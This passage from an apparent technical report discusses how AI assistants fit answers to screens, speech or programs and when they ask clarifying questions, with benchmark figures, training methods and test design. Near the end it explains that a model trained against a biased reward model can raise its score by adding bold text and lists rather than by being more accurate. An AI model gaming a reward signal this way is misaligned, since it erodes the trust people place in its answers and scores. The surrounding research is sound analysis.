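The grading also favored long answers. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions. It often covered several meanings like this, and it scored higher than the methods that asked questions, even though it asked none. According to the paper, the grading didn't penalize length or unwanted material as long as the answer stayed on topic. When such an answer is read aloud, the user has to sit through the whole list instead of finding the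 right film in a few seconds, as they could on a screen.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly for the follow-up question it allows. Nobody tested it on destinations. A developer could replace the five meanings with five destinations, but the model would need a reliable way to score how well a draft suits each one.

### Where the loss figures could come from

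The losses in these examples are invented, but a developer could base real ones on time. Suppose people take 20 seconds longer to find a figure in a paragraph than in a table, and 5 seconds to read and answer a question. If each point represents ten seconds, the loss is 2 points for unnecessary prose and 0.5 for a question. The 15-point loss for sending a question to a program then represents two and a half minutes of somebody's time, which seems low if an employee has to discover the bad record before fixing it.

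Measuring only time leaves out annoyance. A developer can measure annoyance by having people choose between answering a question first and getting an immediate answer that might include an unnecessary paragraph. If people start to prefer the question when the chance of an unnecessary paragraph reaches 25%, the question's penalty is a quarter of the paragraph's 2 points, or 0.5 again.

A product's logs can show how often users ask for a table or say that they didn't understand. These counts probably underestimate the harm from missing structure, because they miss users who put up with the answer or gave up. They also leave out programs that process the answers.

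A language model could estimate the losses, as it does in REVOIR, but its scores need checking. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study, people preferred one answer in 57 of 96 paired comparisons, and their choice matched the model's ranking in 41 of those 57. A model that reads a transcript may be even less reliable on format, because the transcript doesn't convey how asterisks sound when read aloud. The model would need the audio or a description of what the listener hears.

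Rough figures are good enough if the best choice stays the same when they change. The case against asking is fairly secure. With a 10% chance that the reader is a program and a 0.5-point penalty for asking a person, the penalty for sending a question to a program would have to fall from 15 points to below 8.4 before asking became the best option. The choice between answering in prose without comment and stating an assumption is much less secure, because it changes if the penalty for a stray remark in the customer's record is 6.1 points instead of 5.

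A question that isn't worth asking most people may be worth asking screen reader users, for whom unnecessary prose in a long answer led to a loss of 6 points, compared with 2 for other people. But the assistant should ask about what they want, such as whether to add headings, so that they don't have to disclose a disability to get a usable answer.

### What a question costs in speech

Spoken questions take longer to deliver than written ones. OpenAI's question about the Giants names three teams and their leagues in 35 words, which take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The shorter question "Baseball or football?" takes just over a second. It leaves out the Japanese team, but a fan of that team can easily say so. REVOIR's smallest word allowance would also need changing for speech, because the 100 words it permits without penalty take 40 seconds to say.

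When an assistant asks a question aloud, the user has to remember the options, and speech recognition may transcribe the reply incorrectly. Someone who is driving has to divide their attention to answer. If the assistant uses separate components for transcription, model processing and speech synthesis, each question also adds another round of all three before the answer begins.

Wrong answers also waste more time in speech. Reading out the wrong baseball roster, with 26 names at two seconds each, takes 52 seconds, whereas a user looking at a screen would see the mistake at once. A short question may therefore be more worthwhile in speech than in text, even though it takes longer. This advantage is smaller if the user can interrupt, because someone who says "No, the football team" after the first name loses only a few seconds.

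A question about the destination has to make sense wherever the person receives it. "Would you like this as a table or a short summary?" is easy to understand on a screen or through a loudspeaker, but the reply doesn't reveal which one the person is using, and a listener who chooses the table will find it hard to follow. On a smart speaker that can send messages, "Should I read this out or send it to your phone?" is better because the reply settles both the format and the destination.

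Screen reader users may also have to switch out of browse mode and back to reply in a chat window. An assistant that asks should save the reply, if the user agrees, so that they don't have to answer the same question in every chat.

OpenAI recommends that an assistant ask its question and start on the task at the same time when feasible. On a screen, the question can go above or below a draft, and the user can look at either first. The order matters in speech. If a caller reports a burst pipe, the water company's assistant should first tell them to shut off the water, then ask whether to text them the remaining steps. If the question came first, the caller might start answering it while the assistant was still explaining how to stop the leak.

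## How often models ask, and how they are trained to

Researchers have measured how often models ask questions, and their figures for GPT-4.1 range from 0.3% to 78%. Differences in the instructions probably explain much of that range.

### Recognizing ambiguity without acting on it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real Google searches. Annotators had labeled 575 of the questions ambiguous. A typical example is "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses.

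Su and Cardie used the questions in two tests. In one, they told the model to answer directly and used GPT-5 nano to check whether the reply asked for clarification. In the other, they asked the model to judge whether the question was ambiguous.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged clear | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% |
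| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o recognized most of the ambiguous questions but asked about almost none. It also judged 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked every time it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked 725 times in 1,000 searches, 263 of them unnecessarily. A model therefore needs to identify ambiguous questions more accurately as well as ask about them more often.

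Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it also did so on 5.4% of the clear questions, so it was no better than chance at choosing when to ask. The two Claude models are listed as version 3.5 in the paper's main text but 4.5 in an appendix, so it is unclear which version was tested.

Su and Cardie repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The models gave more correct answers and asked even fewer questions. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and GPT-4o's fell to zero. GPT-4o also recognized fewer ambiguous questions as ambiguous, 62.4% compared with 80.3% without the passages. Su and Cardie think that the passages make a question look answerable. A passage can supply an actress's name without showing which film the user had in mind. An assistant that searches the web or reads uploaded files may have the same problem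 working out where its answer will go, because relevant facts don't show whether the user will read the answer or hear it.

### Six kinds of user

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models an explicit choice between asking and answering. The researchers collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", and continued each with six kinds of simulated user, producing 6,120 conversations of two or three turns.

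GPT-4.1 chose to ask a question in response to 77.7% of the opening requests. It recognized a similar share of the ambiguous searches in Su and Cardie's test, where they had told it to answer directly. The two sets differ, and "Help me write a report" is more obviously incomplete than a question about Annie. Even so, a developer who wants a model to ask questions should tell it that it can.

After the simulated user replied, the model had to choose again. The table shows how often three of the models chose correctly:

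| The user's reply | Right choice | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69.2% | 36.8% | 96.6% |
| Vague | Ask again | 81.9% | 94.8% | 36.5% |
| Off topic | Ask again | 89.1% | 96.1% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 82.0% | 91.9% | 42.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 69.9% | 93.7% | 38.8% |
| Refusal to clarify | Answer | 40.7% | 35.6% | 72.9% |

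Qwen 2.5 7B tended to answer too early, as Luo and colleagues conclude models generally do, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked too many questions. It asked again after 63% of the precise replies and 64% of the refusals. Some of the questions after precise replies may have been reasonable, since one exact detail doesn't settle everything about a report. Asking again after a refusal is harder to defend, because a caller who has said "just tell me" doesn't want a second question about whether to send the steps by text.

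The paper also reports that accuracy drops sharply as conversations get longer, but much of the drop seems to come from the scoring. The second-turn figures probably count a second turn as correct only if the first was correct too. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 71.8% on the first turn and 46.1% on the second. The paper's results by type of user, which appear to cover the second turn alone, give o3 an average of 64.2%, and 71.8% of 64.2% is 46.1%. The same multiplication comes within one point of the reported figure for all ten models. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on the second turn alone (71.2%) than on the first (53.4%).

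Luo and colleagues improved these decisions without training by splitting the work into five calls to the same model. Their system, ClarifyAgent, marks each needed fact as known, missing or contradictory, predicts the type of user, and then decides whether to ask. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 71.2% to 88.4%, and its score after refusals rose from 44.4% to 81.7%. A developer could add the answer's destination to the list of facts, although five calls per turn would cause a noticeable delay on a phone line.

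### Whether the questions come at the right moment

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle that a person and an AI model solve together. The person sees the finished pattern and describes each piece. The model sees 24 pieces, many of them alike, and has to pick the right one. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the model should ask which one they mean.

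The researchers replayed recorded instructions to three models. When given pictures of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. A newer model doesn't necessarily ask more, so developers who depend on a model's questions should recheck how often it asks them after an upgrade.

GPT-5 asked questions on 22.3% of the instructions for which the model in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece, and on 11.1% of those for which that model had chosen correctly, so its questions were fairly well timed. When the researchers described the puzzle in words instead of pictures, GPT-5 asked more often, but its questions were no longer clearly well timed. The other two models asked too rarely for the researchers to judge their timing.

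When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the models reported more uncertainty and placed fewer pieces. When they kept the instructions the same and added look-alike pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' reported uncertainty hardly changed. A model often became confident in the wrong look-alike. An unknown destination resembles the second case, because a question like "Which three folders take up the most space?" is precise, and the doubt about how to answer it comes entirely from not knowing where the answer will go.

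Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether a person could catch the model's mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded moves and asked what they would do next. About a fifth of these people could see the puzzle board. Among the rest, some saw the model's original message, which often just repeated the instruction, and others saw a version with extra information:

| Message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
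|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and warnings on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and warnings based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

This is good evidence that stating assumptions helps when the statement describes what the assistant did. The description helped people reject wrong moves and did almost no harm when the move was correct. Telling a reader "I've left out the table" helps in a similar way. Warnings worked well only when the researchers, who knew the correct piece, decided where to put them. Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty made people reject many correct moves. An assistant should therefore be slower to add "I'm not sure this is the right format" than to say which format it chose. However, the participants judged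 recordings, and people doing their own tasks may pay less attention.

### Agents that ask, stop or assume

Current models still rarely ask for clarification in some kinds of work. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%.

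Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 that all the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with the requirements. Asking about an omitted requirement didn't always help. On information tasks, agents did so 33 times and then met the requirement in 10 cases. They met the same requirements 61% of the time when they worked from the original request. This was partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task.

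Agents ask much more often when users say they want to be consulted. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review things first, compared with 16% where the user told the agent to act. A similar sentence in saved preferences, such as "Ask me before choosing a format for anything long", might get an assistant to ask where its answer will be used.

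Agents' responses also depend on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes the goal, some of the context or a constraint from a task. When the goal was missing, agents left the task unfinished without breaking any rules in 80% of runs. They kept working when a constraint was missing. In one such task, creating a storage area, 49 of 60 runs finished the job but broke the missing constraint, and no run succeeded. An unknown destination is more like a missing constraint than a missing goal, because it doesn't stop the agent from working.

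*CONTRA* (2026) compares ways of deciding when to ask a question in programming tasks. Methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method, has the model write several programs and asks a question if they behave differently, which leads to many unnecessary questions. The paper's own method starts with a possible question, checks that the instructions haven't already answered it, and has the model write a program for each likely answer. It keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. This method gave the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions with all four coding agents tested.

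An assistant could use the same check to decide whether to ask about format. It would draft one reply for a screen and another for a loudspeaker, and skip the question if the two matched. The drafts would match for "Paris is the capital of France" but differ for the log files.

Having the model rate the request takes less computation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model for a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent has to ask the user for clarification. The puzzle experiment suggests a weakness in this method, since a model may give a clearly worded request a low score even when the surroundings leave two possibilities open.

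Timing also matters during a long task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a question about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent had done 10% of the work, while a question about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking any kind of question gave worse results than never asking. A question about where the answer will go may stay useful for longer, because an agent can often choose the format when it writes its final reply. This wouldn't apply if the task were to build a slide presentation.

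Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the aim as a balance between pausing too often and not often enough. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This shows that some deployed agents do ask, but not how many of their pauses were necessary.

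### A question can be ambiguous for one model and not for another

In most of these experiments, human annotators or the researchers decided which requests were ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a request is ambiguous also depends on what the model knows. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The paper calls the full set of correct answers *world ambiguity*, and the part that a given model knows *model ambiguity*. A model that knows only the 2016 film can give only one answer, so asking which film the user means wouldn't change its answer.

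Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model knows:

1. The model lists every plausible answer, several times over.
2. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding "in the 1967 film".
3. The model answers each rewritten question several times.
4. The software keeps an answer if it comes back often enough.

If no answers remain, the model should decline. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask. Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with three other ways of finding the answers, using four models and three question sets. CircleClar was the most accurate in seven of the 12 pairings of model and question set. It helped small models most, but GPT-5.5 did better with another method on the most carefully checked questions.

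This approach avoids questions whose answers the model couldn't use, but the user can still get a wrong answer. For example, someone who means the 1967 film will still get "Scarlett Johansson" if the model has no information about that film.

The method would also miss most cases where an answer's destination is unclear. Tang and colleagues group answers by meaning, so a table and a sentence that contain the same facts count as one answer. CircleClar would find a single answer to the question about log files and recommend answering without asking the user.

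### Why training can discourage questions

AI companies train assistants partly on people's preferences. A rater typically reads a conversation, compares two possible replies and picks the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this makes raters less likely to pick a clarifying question. An answer looks complete even if it rests on a guess, while a question is useful only once the user has replied, and the rater never sees that reply.

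Benchmarks can also favor models that guess over models that ask. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and the benchmark gives one point for a correct first reply. A guess earns half a point on average, while a clarifying question earns nothing. A company that chooses between versions of a model by this score will favor the version that guesses.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply first asks about the user's preferences. The finished code scored higher for immediate helpfulness, although it was wrong, while the question scored higher over the whole conversation because it led to code that passed every test.

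These examples show how ordinary scoring can discourage questions, but they don't prove that scoring is the main reason commercial models seldom ask. Instructions to answer directly also have an effect, and a company's choice to avoid annoying its users might too.

### Scoring a question by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues changed what the training rewards. Their procedure works like this:

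1. They take a question to which different people gave different correct answers. Each answer stands for one simulated user.
2. One model writes six possible clarifying questions, and another writes a direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question according to the answer they want.
4. A model uses that reply to give a final answer.
5. The score for a clarifying question is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The score for the direct answer is the share of users it satisfies immediately. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.
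6. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

The procedure could also be applied to destinations. For example, ten people might ask about log files, seven of them at a screen and three listening. A table would satisfy 70% of them, while a question about the destination could satisfy all ten, so the procedure would select the question. If all ten were at a screen, both responses would score 100%, and the procedure would select the table.

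However, only the tie-break counts against asking a question. If 99 people were reading on a screen and one was listening, asking would still score higher, by 100% to 99%, although it would delay 99 people to help one. The value-of-information rule avoids this by subtracting a penalty for asking.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B and measure how well its answers matched the ones users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100:

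| Training | How often it asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | Never | 24.8 |
| On examples of clarifying questions | Always | 31.5 |
| The same, plus ordinary preferences | Always | 30.9 |
| The same, plus preferences based on the final answer | Always | 36.5 |
| To choose between asking and answering, using the final answer | 57% of the time | 29.1 |

This model's questions improved with preferences based on the final answer, but not with ordinary preferences. The models learned more about what to ask than about when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% expected from asking at random.

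The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones because they knew the correct answer. That may be why asking raised Llama 3's score on clear questions as well, from 31.2 to 42.9. Someone looking up a fact usually can't give such helpful hints. This would be less of a problem if the model asked where its answer was going, because people know whether they are reading or listening.

Wu and colleagues look further ahead. For each reply the model might give, their software simulates the next few turns with GPT-4o mini as the user, then scores the whole conversation:

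```text
score = task success − length penalty + interactivity
```

The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. Another AI model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply is the average over several simulated conversations. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and the computation required.

In simulated programming conversations, Llama 3.1 8B produced working code 9.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% when a prompt encouraged it to ask questions and 13.0% with the new training. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write documents with one of the three versions. People spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. A user of the prompted version complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A user of the trained model also said it asked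 for information they had already given.

The trained model also asked more clarifying questions on a reading test that it hadn't practiced on. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, compared with 4.4%. The test has 123 ambiguous questions and 932 clear ones, so 258 of the trained model's 323 clarifying questions were unnecessary, as were 41 of GPT-4o's 60. The reward used in training may have encouraged this, because it was based on interactivity as well as success.

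Most users of a chat app can see their screen, so an assistant trained this way could ask many unnecessary questions about where its answers will go. A developer who trains a model to ask should give it mostly cases where the destination is clear, in roughly the same proportion as in real use.

Simpler training can work in a narrow field. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that a programming model trained on examples of good questions asked for clarification on 63.6% of incomplete problems. Its rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double that of the models it was compared with.

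### Giving several answers at once

A model can also learn to cover several meanings without asking. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list each plausible reading of a request with its own answer. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. The model writes a labeled database query for each reading.

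The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous. If it is, the reward is the share of all the correct answers that the model found, so finding two out of three earns two-thirds. If the request is clear, the reward is the share of the model's answers that were correct, so one correct answer and two unnecessary ones earn one-third. This teaches the model to give answers for additional interpretations only when they are needed.

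After training, the model found every correct answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests, up from 3.8%. On a test of questions about short passages, that share rose from 45.5% to 61.0%. But when the passage questions were clear, only 40.7% of the trained model's answers were correct, because it kept adding unnecessary interpretations. That figure was almost exactly the same before training.

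Several answers, such as the long list of actors from *Miracle on 34th Street*, suit a reader better than a listener, and a program that expects one query can't use two. The method therefore works best when the assistant already has information about where its answer will go. It could still help when only the application has that information, because the model could write one version for reading and another for listening, and the application could deliver the right one.

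### From the meaning of a request to the destination of its answer

None of these experiments measured whether a model asks where its answer will go. *SWE-Clar* (2026) comes closest. In it, a coding agent questions a simulated client before building software, and is instructed to find out how people will run the software and what its inputs and outputs should be. But these questions concern the software, not the agent's own replies, and an agent that asks when instructed might not ask otherwise. *ClarEval* (2026), another test for coding agents, also instructs them to ask when a request is unclear.

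Coding agents seem to understand what a person wants better than they understand what other software needs. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measures how much of the necessary information agents gather before they write code. The agents did best on the purpose and scope of a change, and worse on how the code connects to other code and what its data means. Codex covered only 41.9% of the expected points about data. A model that overlooks those details could also overlook that a program will read its reply, but this is a guess based on a related task.

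Models probably also rarely ask where their answers will go, and they may ask even less often than these results suggest, because the wording of a request doesn't show that its destination is missing. How well they would choose when to ask is much harder to predict from these results.

The training methods would also have to score how well a reply suits its destination, because a score based only on meaning rates a table and a sentence equally if they have the same content. They would also need cases in which nobody answers the model's question. Simulated users nearly always answer, so a model trained with them may learn to expect a person to be there every time.

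Suppose Zhang and colleagues' procedure included ten recipients: seven people reading a screen, two people listening, and one program that saves whatever text it receives. A table would work for seven of the ten and a question for nine, so the model would be trained to ask. But the program would save the question in a customer's record, and the procedure would treat this as no worse than a listener hearing a table. The model could learn to avoid that failure only if a developer penalized it much more heavily.

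## Testing whether an assistant fits its answers to the destination

A developer can test how an assistant handles destinations by sending it the same request several times, changing only the information about where the answer will go. Any consistent difference between the answers then comes from that information.

### One request in several contexts

Here are five versions of the question about log files:

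```text
No clue:      How do I free some disk space on this server?

Weak clue:    how do i free some disk space on this server

Strong clue:  I keep hearing "asterisk". How do I free some disk
              space on this server?

Declaration:  (system prompt) A text-to-speech program reads your
              replies aloud.
              (user) How do I free some disk space on this server?

False clue:   My smart speaker was no help with this. How do I free
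              some disk space on this server?
```

The first four cases range from no evidence that the answer will be spoken aloud to an explicit statement that it will be. In the last case, the user mentions a speaker they have given up on, so the assistant should keep the table and the command in its answer.

Everything except the clue has to stay the same, including the model, its settings, its tools and any earlier messages. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, warns that a model name such as "gpt-4o" can point to different versions over time, so the developer should record the exact version. An extra sentence can also change an answer just by making the request longer or chattier. To check for this, the developer can add an irrelevant sentence, such as "The server is in our Leeds office," to the request without the clue.

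The developer has to decide in advance which format is right for each version. A statement that the answer will be spoken rules out a table, but when there is only a weak clue about the destination, the right format depends on how many of the product's answers go somewhere that doesn't render Markdown.

The test should include requests whose best format depends on the destination, such as requests for comparisons, commands, links and long procedures. It should also include requests like "What is the capital of France?", where the assistant has no reason to change its format or ask which one to use.

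### Judging each answer where it lands

If the answer is for a program, the test should pass the raw reply to the product's parser, then compare the parsed values with known correct ones. The comparison is needed because a reply can parse without errors and still contain a wrong value, such as an incorrect folder size.

For speech, Thonet and colleagues used a simple text check alongside their transcription and listening tests. It searches for symbols, abbreviations, web addresses and badly written prices or times, and scores the text from 1 to 5. The scores correlated strongly with the other two measures, so a developer could run the check after every change to a prompt. But it would probably pass "three point forty-five dollars", so somebody should still listen to a sample before release.

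Terminals set a trap for testers. A test script usually collects a program's output through a pipe, and a program that checks `isatty` will then behave as if no terminal were present. On Linux, the `script` command avoids this by running the program in a simulated terminal, here 80 columns wide:

```bash
script -q -c "stty cols 80; assistant 'How do I free disk space?'" out.txt
```

(`assistant` stands for the tool being tested.) The developer can then look for table rows that wrap, copy the suggested command from the window and compare it character by character with the correct one.

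The screen reader NVDA has a speech viewer that displays everything it speaks as text. The tester opens the answer in the real chat window, presses H to move through the headings, steps through any list or table, and saves what the viewer shows. If pressing H skips a line that looks like a heading, the answer or the page has failed.

### What to count

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
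| Failure to adapt | Answers that don't work at their destination | Requests with a strong clue or a declaration |
| Adaptation without cause | Answers that drop useful formatting | Requests from a screen, with no clue or a false one |
| Needless questions | Questions about the destination | Requests where the context settles it or the format makes no difference |
| Content lost in adapting | Required facts missing from the adapted answer | Required facts in the screen version |
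| Persistence after a correction | Later answers that respect the correction | Later answers to which it still applies |

The first two rates need to be weighted by how often answers are spoken or shown on screens in real use. Suppose an assistant fails to adapt 20% of its spoken answers and needlessly adapts 3% of its answers on screens. If 100 of 10,000 answers are spoken and the rest are shown on screens, the assistant fails to adapt 20 answers and needlessly adapts 297. Even if each failure to adapt does five times as much harm as a needless adaptation, the needless adaptations do more harm in total.

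To measure lost content, the developer lists the required facts before running the test. For the log files, these might be that the nginx and app logs are safe to clear, that the audit logs aren't, and that the deletion is permanent. Losing a critical fact, such as the warning about the audit logs, should fail the whole answer. If the assistant offers to text the command to a caller, the command doesn't count as lost.

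A test that counts only unpronounceable characters can overstate how much a fix improves spoken answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a model that takes in speech and replies in text. A prompt to write for speech cut its average answer from 326 words to 66 and the share of unpronounceable characters from 13.5% to 3.7%. But an AI judge's score for the spoken answers rose only from 2.91 to 2.94 out of 5. With both the prompt and extra training, answers averaged 78 words and scored 3.44. The researchers suspect that the prompt alone cut too much.

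An answer's helpfulness and its suitability for speech need separate scores. Thonet and colleagues criticize Cho and colleagues' listening data for combining the two, which makes it hard to tell why listeners preferred an answer. For their own coffee-shop questions, Thonet and colleagues had an AI judge split each request into its requirements and check the answer against each one, ignoring style.

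To test whether the assistant keeps following a correction, the developer can script a complaint about asterisks followed by ten requests on other subjects, several of which would normally get a table. The developer can record when the formatting comes back as well as how often, because an assistant that scores 80% could be slipping at random or forgetting the complaint after eight answers. The script should also include a correction that expires, such as "I'm driving" followed later by "I'm at my desk now".

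### What 300 requests can show

Suppose that 30 of 300 different requests end in a failure to adapt, a rate of 10%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

```text
1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300)  =  0.034, or 3.4 points
```

The true failure rate for requests like these is therefore probably between 6.6% and 13.4%.

If a second prompt fails on 60 of another 300 requests, it is clearly worse, because the difference is 10 percentage points and the margin is 5.7. If it fails on 24, it looks 2 points better, but the margin is 4.6, so the improvement could easily be luck. Failures would have to fall to 17 for the improvement to exceed the margin.

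The developer can learn more by testing both prompts on the same 300 requests. Suppose 16 requests fail with both prompts, 14 fail only with the old one and two fail only with the new one. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 16 requests with different outcomes would be equally likely to fail with either prompt, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4% of the time. That is good evidence of an improvement, although the new prompt's 18 failures would not have been if they had come from a separate set of requests. Soumik used a test of this kind to compare AI judges and calculated that 400 pairs could reliably detect differences of about 4 to 5 points.

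The formula assumes 300 separate requests. If the developer sends 30 requests ten times each, and each one succeeds or fails consistently, the effective sample size is 30 and the margin is 10.7 points. Dividing 300 requests among four contexts leaves 75 for each, with a margin of 6.8 points at a 10% failure rate. To get a margin of 3.4 points in every context, the developer needs 1,200 answers.

Detecting rare failures takes much larger samples. With no failures in 300 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. A developer who tries 20 new prompts should expect about one to look different from the old prompt by chance, so a promising prompt deserves a second test on new requests.

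### Raters who see only a chat window

A parser can check definitively whether an answer is in a valid format, but for most answers the developer has to rely on people or AI models to judge which of two is better. Their judgment depends on how the answers are presented to them.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices in a chat app that renders Markdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which didn't consistently use Markdown in the API, tended to rank lower. When Scale AI adjusted for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth, but it returned to ninth when Scale AI also adjusted for length and loading time. Plain text would have been an advantage in a product that can't render Markdown, but users of this app couldn't see that.

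AI judges can prefer formatting much more strongly than people do. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made matched pairs by removing one kind of formatting from answers that had it and leaving the rest unchanged. With ties counted as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time. In collections of real ratings, people also favored bold text and lists, but usually less than GPT-4 did.

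Soumik found the same pattern with somewhat newer models. For 30 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in prose, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people, one of them Soumik, saw the Markdown rendered and chose it 57% of the time. The human figure has a margin of about 13 points because there were so few verdicts, but it is still far below Gemini's 97%. In the full set of 50 pairs, the judges' preference for Markdown was strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so some of that preference may reflect real usefulness.

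A developer who uses an AI judge to test answers for a phone line should tell it that callers will hear them, and then check that the judge takes this into account. The developer can give the judge pairs of answers that differ only in format, such as a table and plain sentences, and ask which is better for a screen and which is better for a loudspeaker, repeating each comparison with the answers in the opposite order. A judge that prefers the table for both the screen and the loudspeaker can't measure how well answers suit the phone line. Human raters should listen to the answers instead of reading them, since readers and listeners can prefer different ones.

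### How the bias gets into training

Companies often use preferences to train a *reward model*, which scores answers while another model learns to write them. If the reward model gives extra points for bold text, the model in training can raise its score more easily by adding bold text than by making its answers more accurate.

Very little biased data can make a reward model prefer lists. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without lists, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. After they added pairs in which the version with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, it preferred lists 77.5% of the time. Removing formatted examples from the data didn't fully solve the problem. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training with a reward model whose data contained neither.

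Formatting can also outweigh correctness. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six open reward models on RM-Bench, a set of right and wrong answers. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed in Markdown (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The reward models chose the right answer 84% to 92% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 73% to 76% when the styles matched, and 34% to 54% when the wrong answer had the richer style. These figures combine the effects of length and Markdown.

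Sun and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by switching off ten features inside the reward model that respond to Markdown. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average when the wrong answer had the richer style. It fell by 5.1 points when the right answer did, because the model could no longer use formatting to identify it.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, used real votes instead of rewritten answers. They selected comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer even though it had no more formatting than the other. Five open reward models agreed with people on between 20% and 51% of these comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Editing the part of the model that produces the final score raised agreement by an average of 18 percentage points. The comparisons were deliberately difficult, so the reward models would agree with people more often on ordinary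 ones.

Both corrections reduce the effect of formatting on a reward model's scores, which helps when the scores are meant to measure correctness. However, a reward model that gave formatting no weight would score a table read over the phone the same as a clear sentence. Training an assistant to fit its answers to the destination requires a reward model that scores the table higher on a screen and the sentence higher over the phone, so the reward model needs ratings from both settings.

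### What style-controlled rankings correct

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. In August 2024, its operators began to estimate how much style affected the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which gives each model a strength and each feature of style a weight. The chance that model A beats model B is then

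```text
σ(strength of A − strength of B + weight × difference in style)
```

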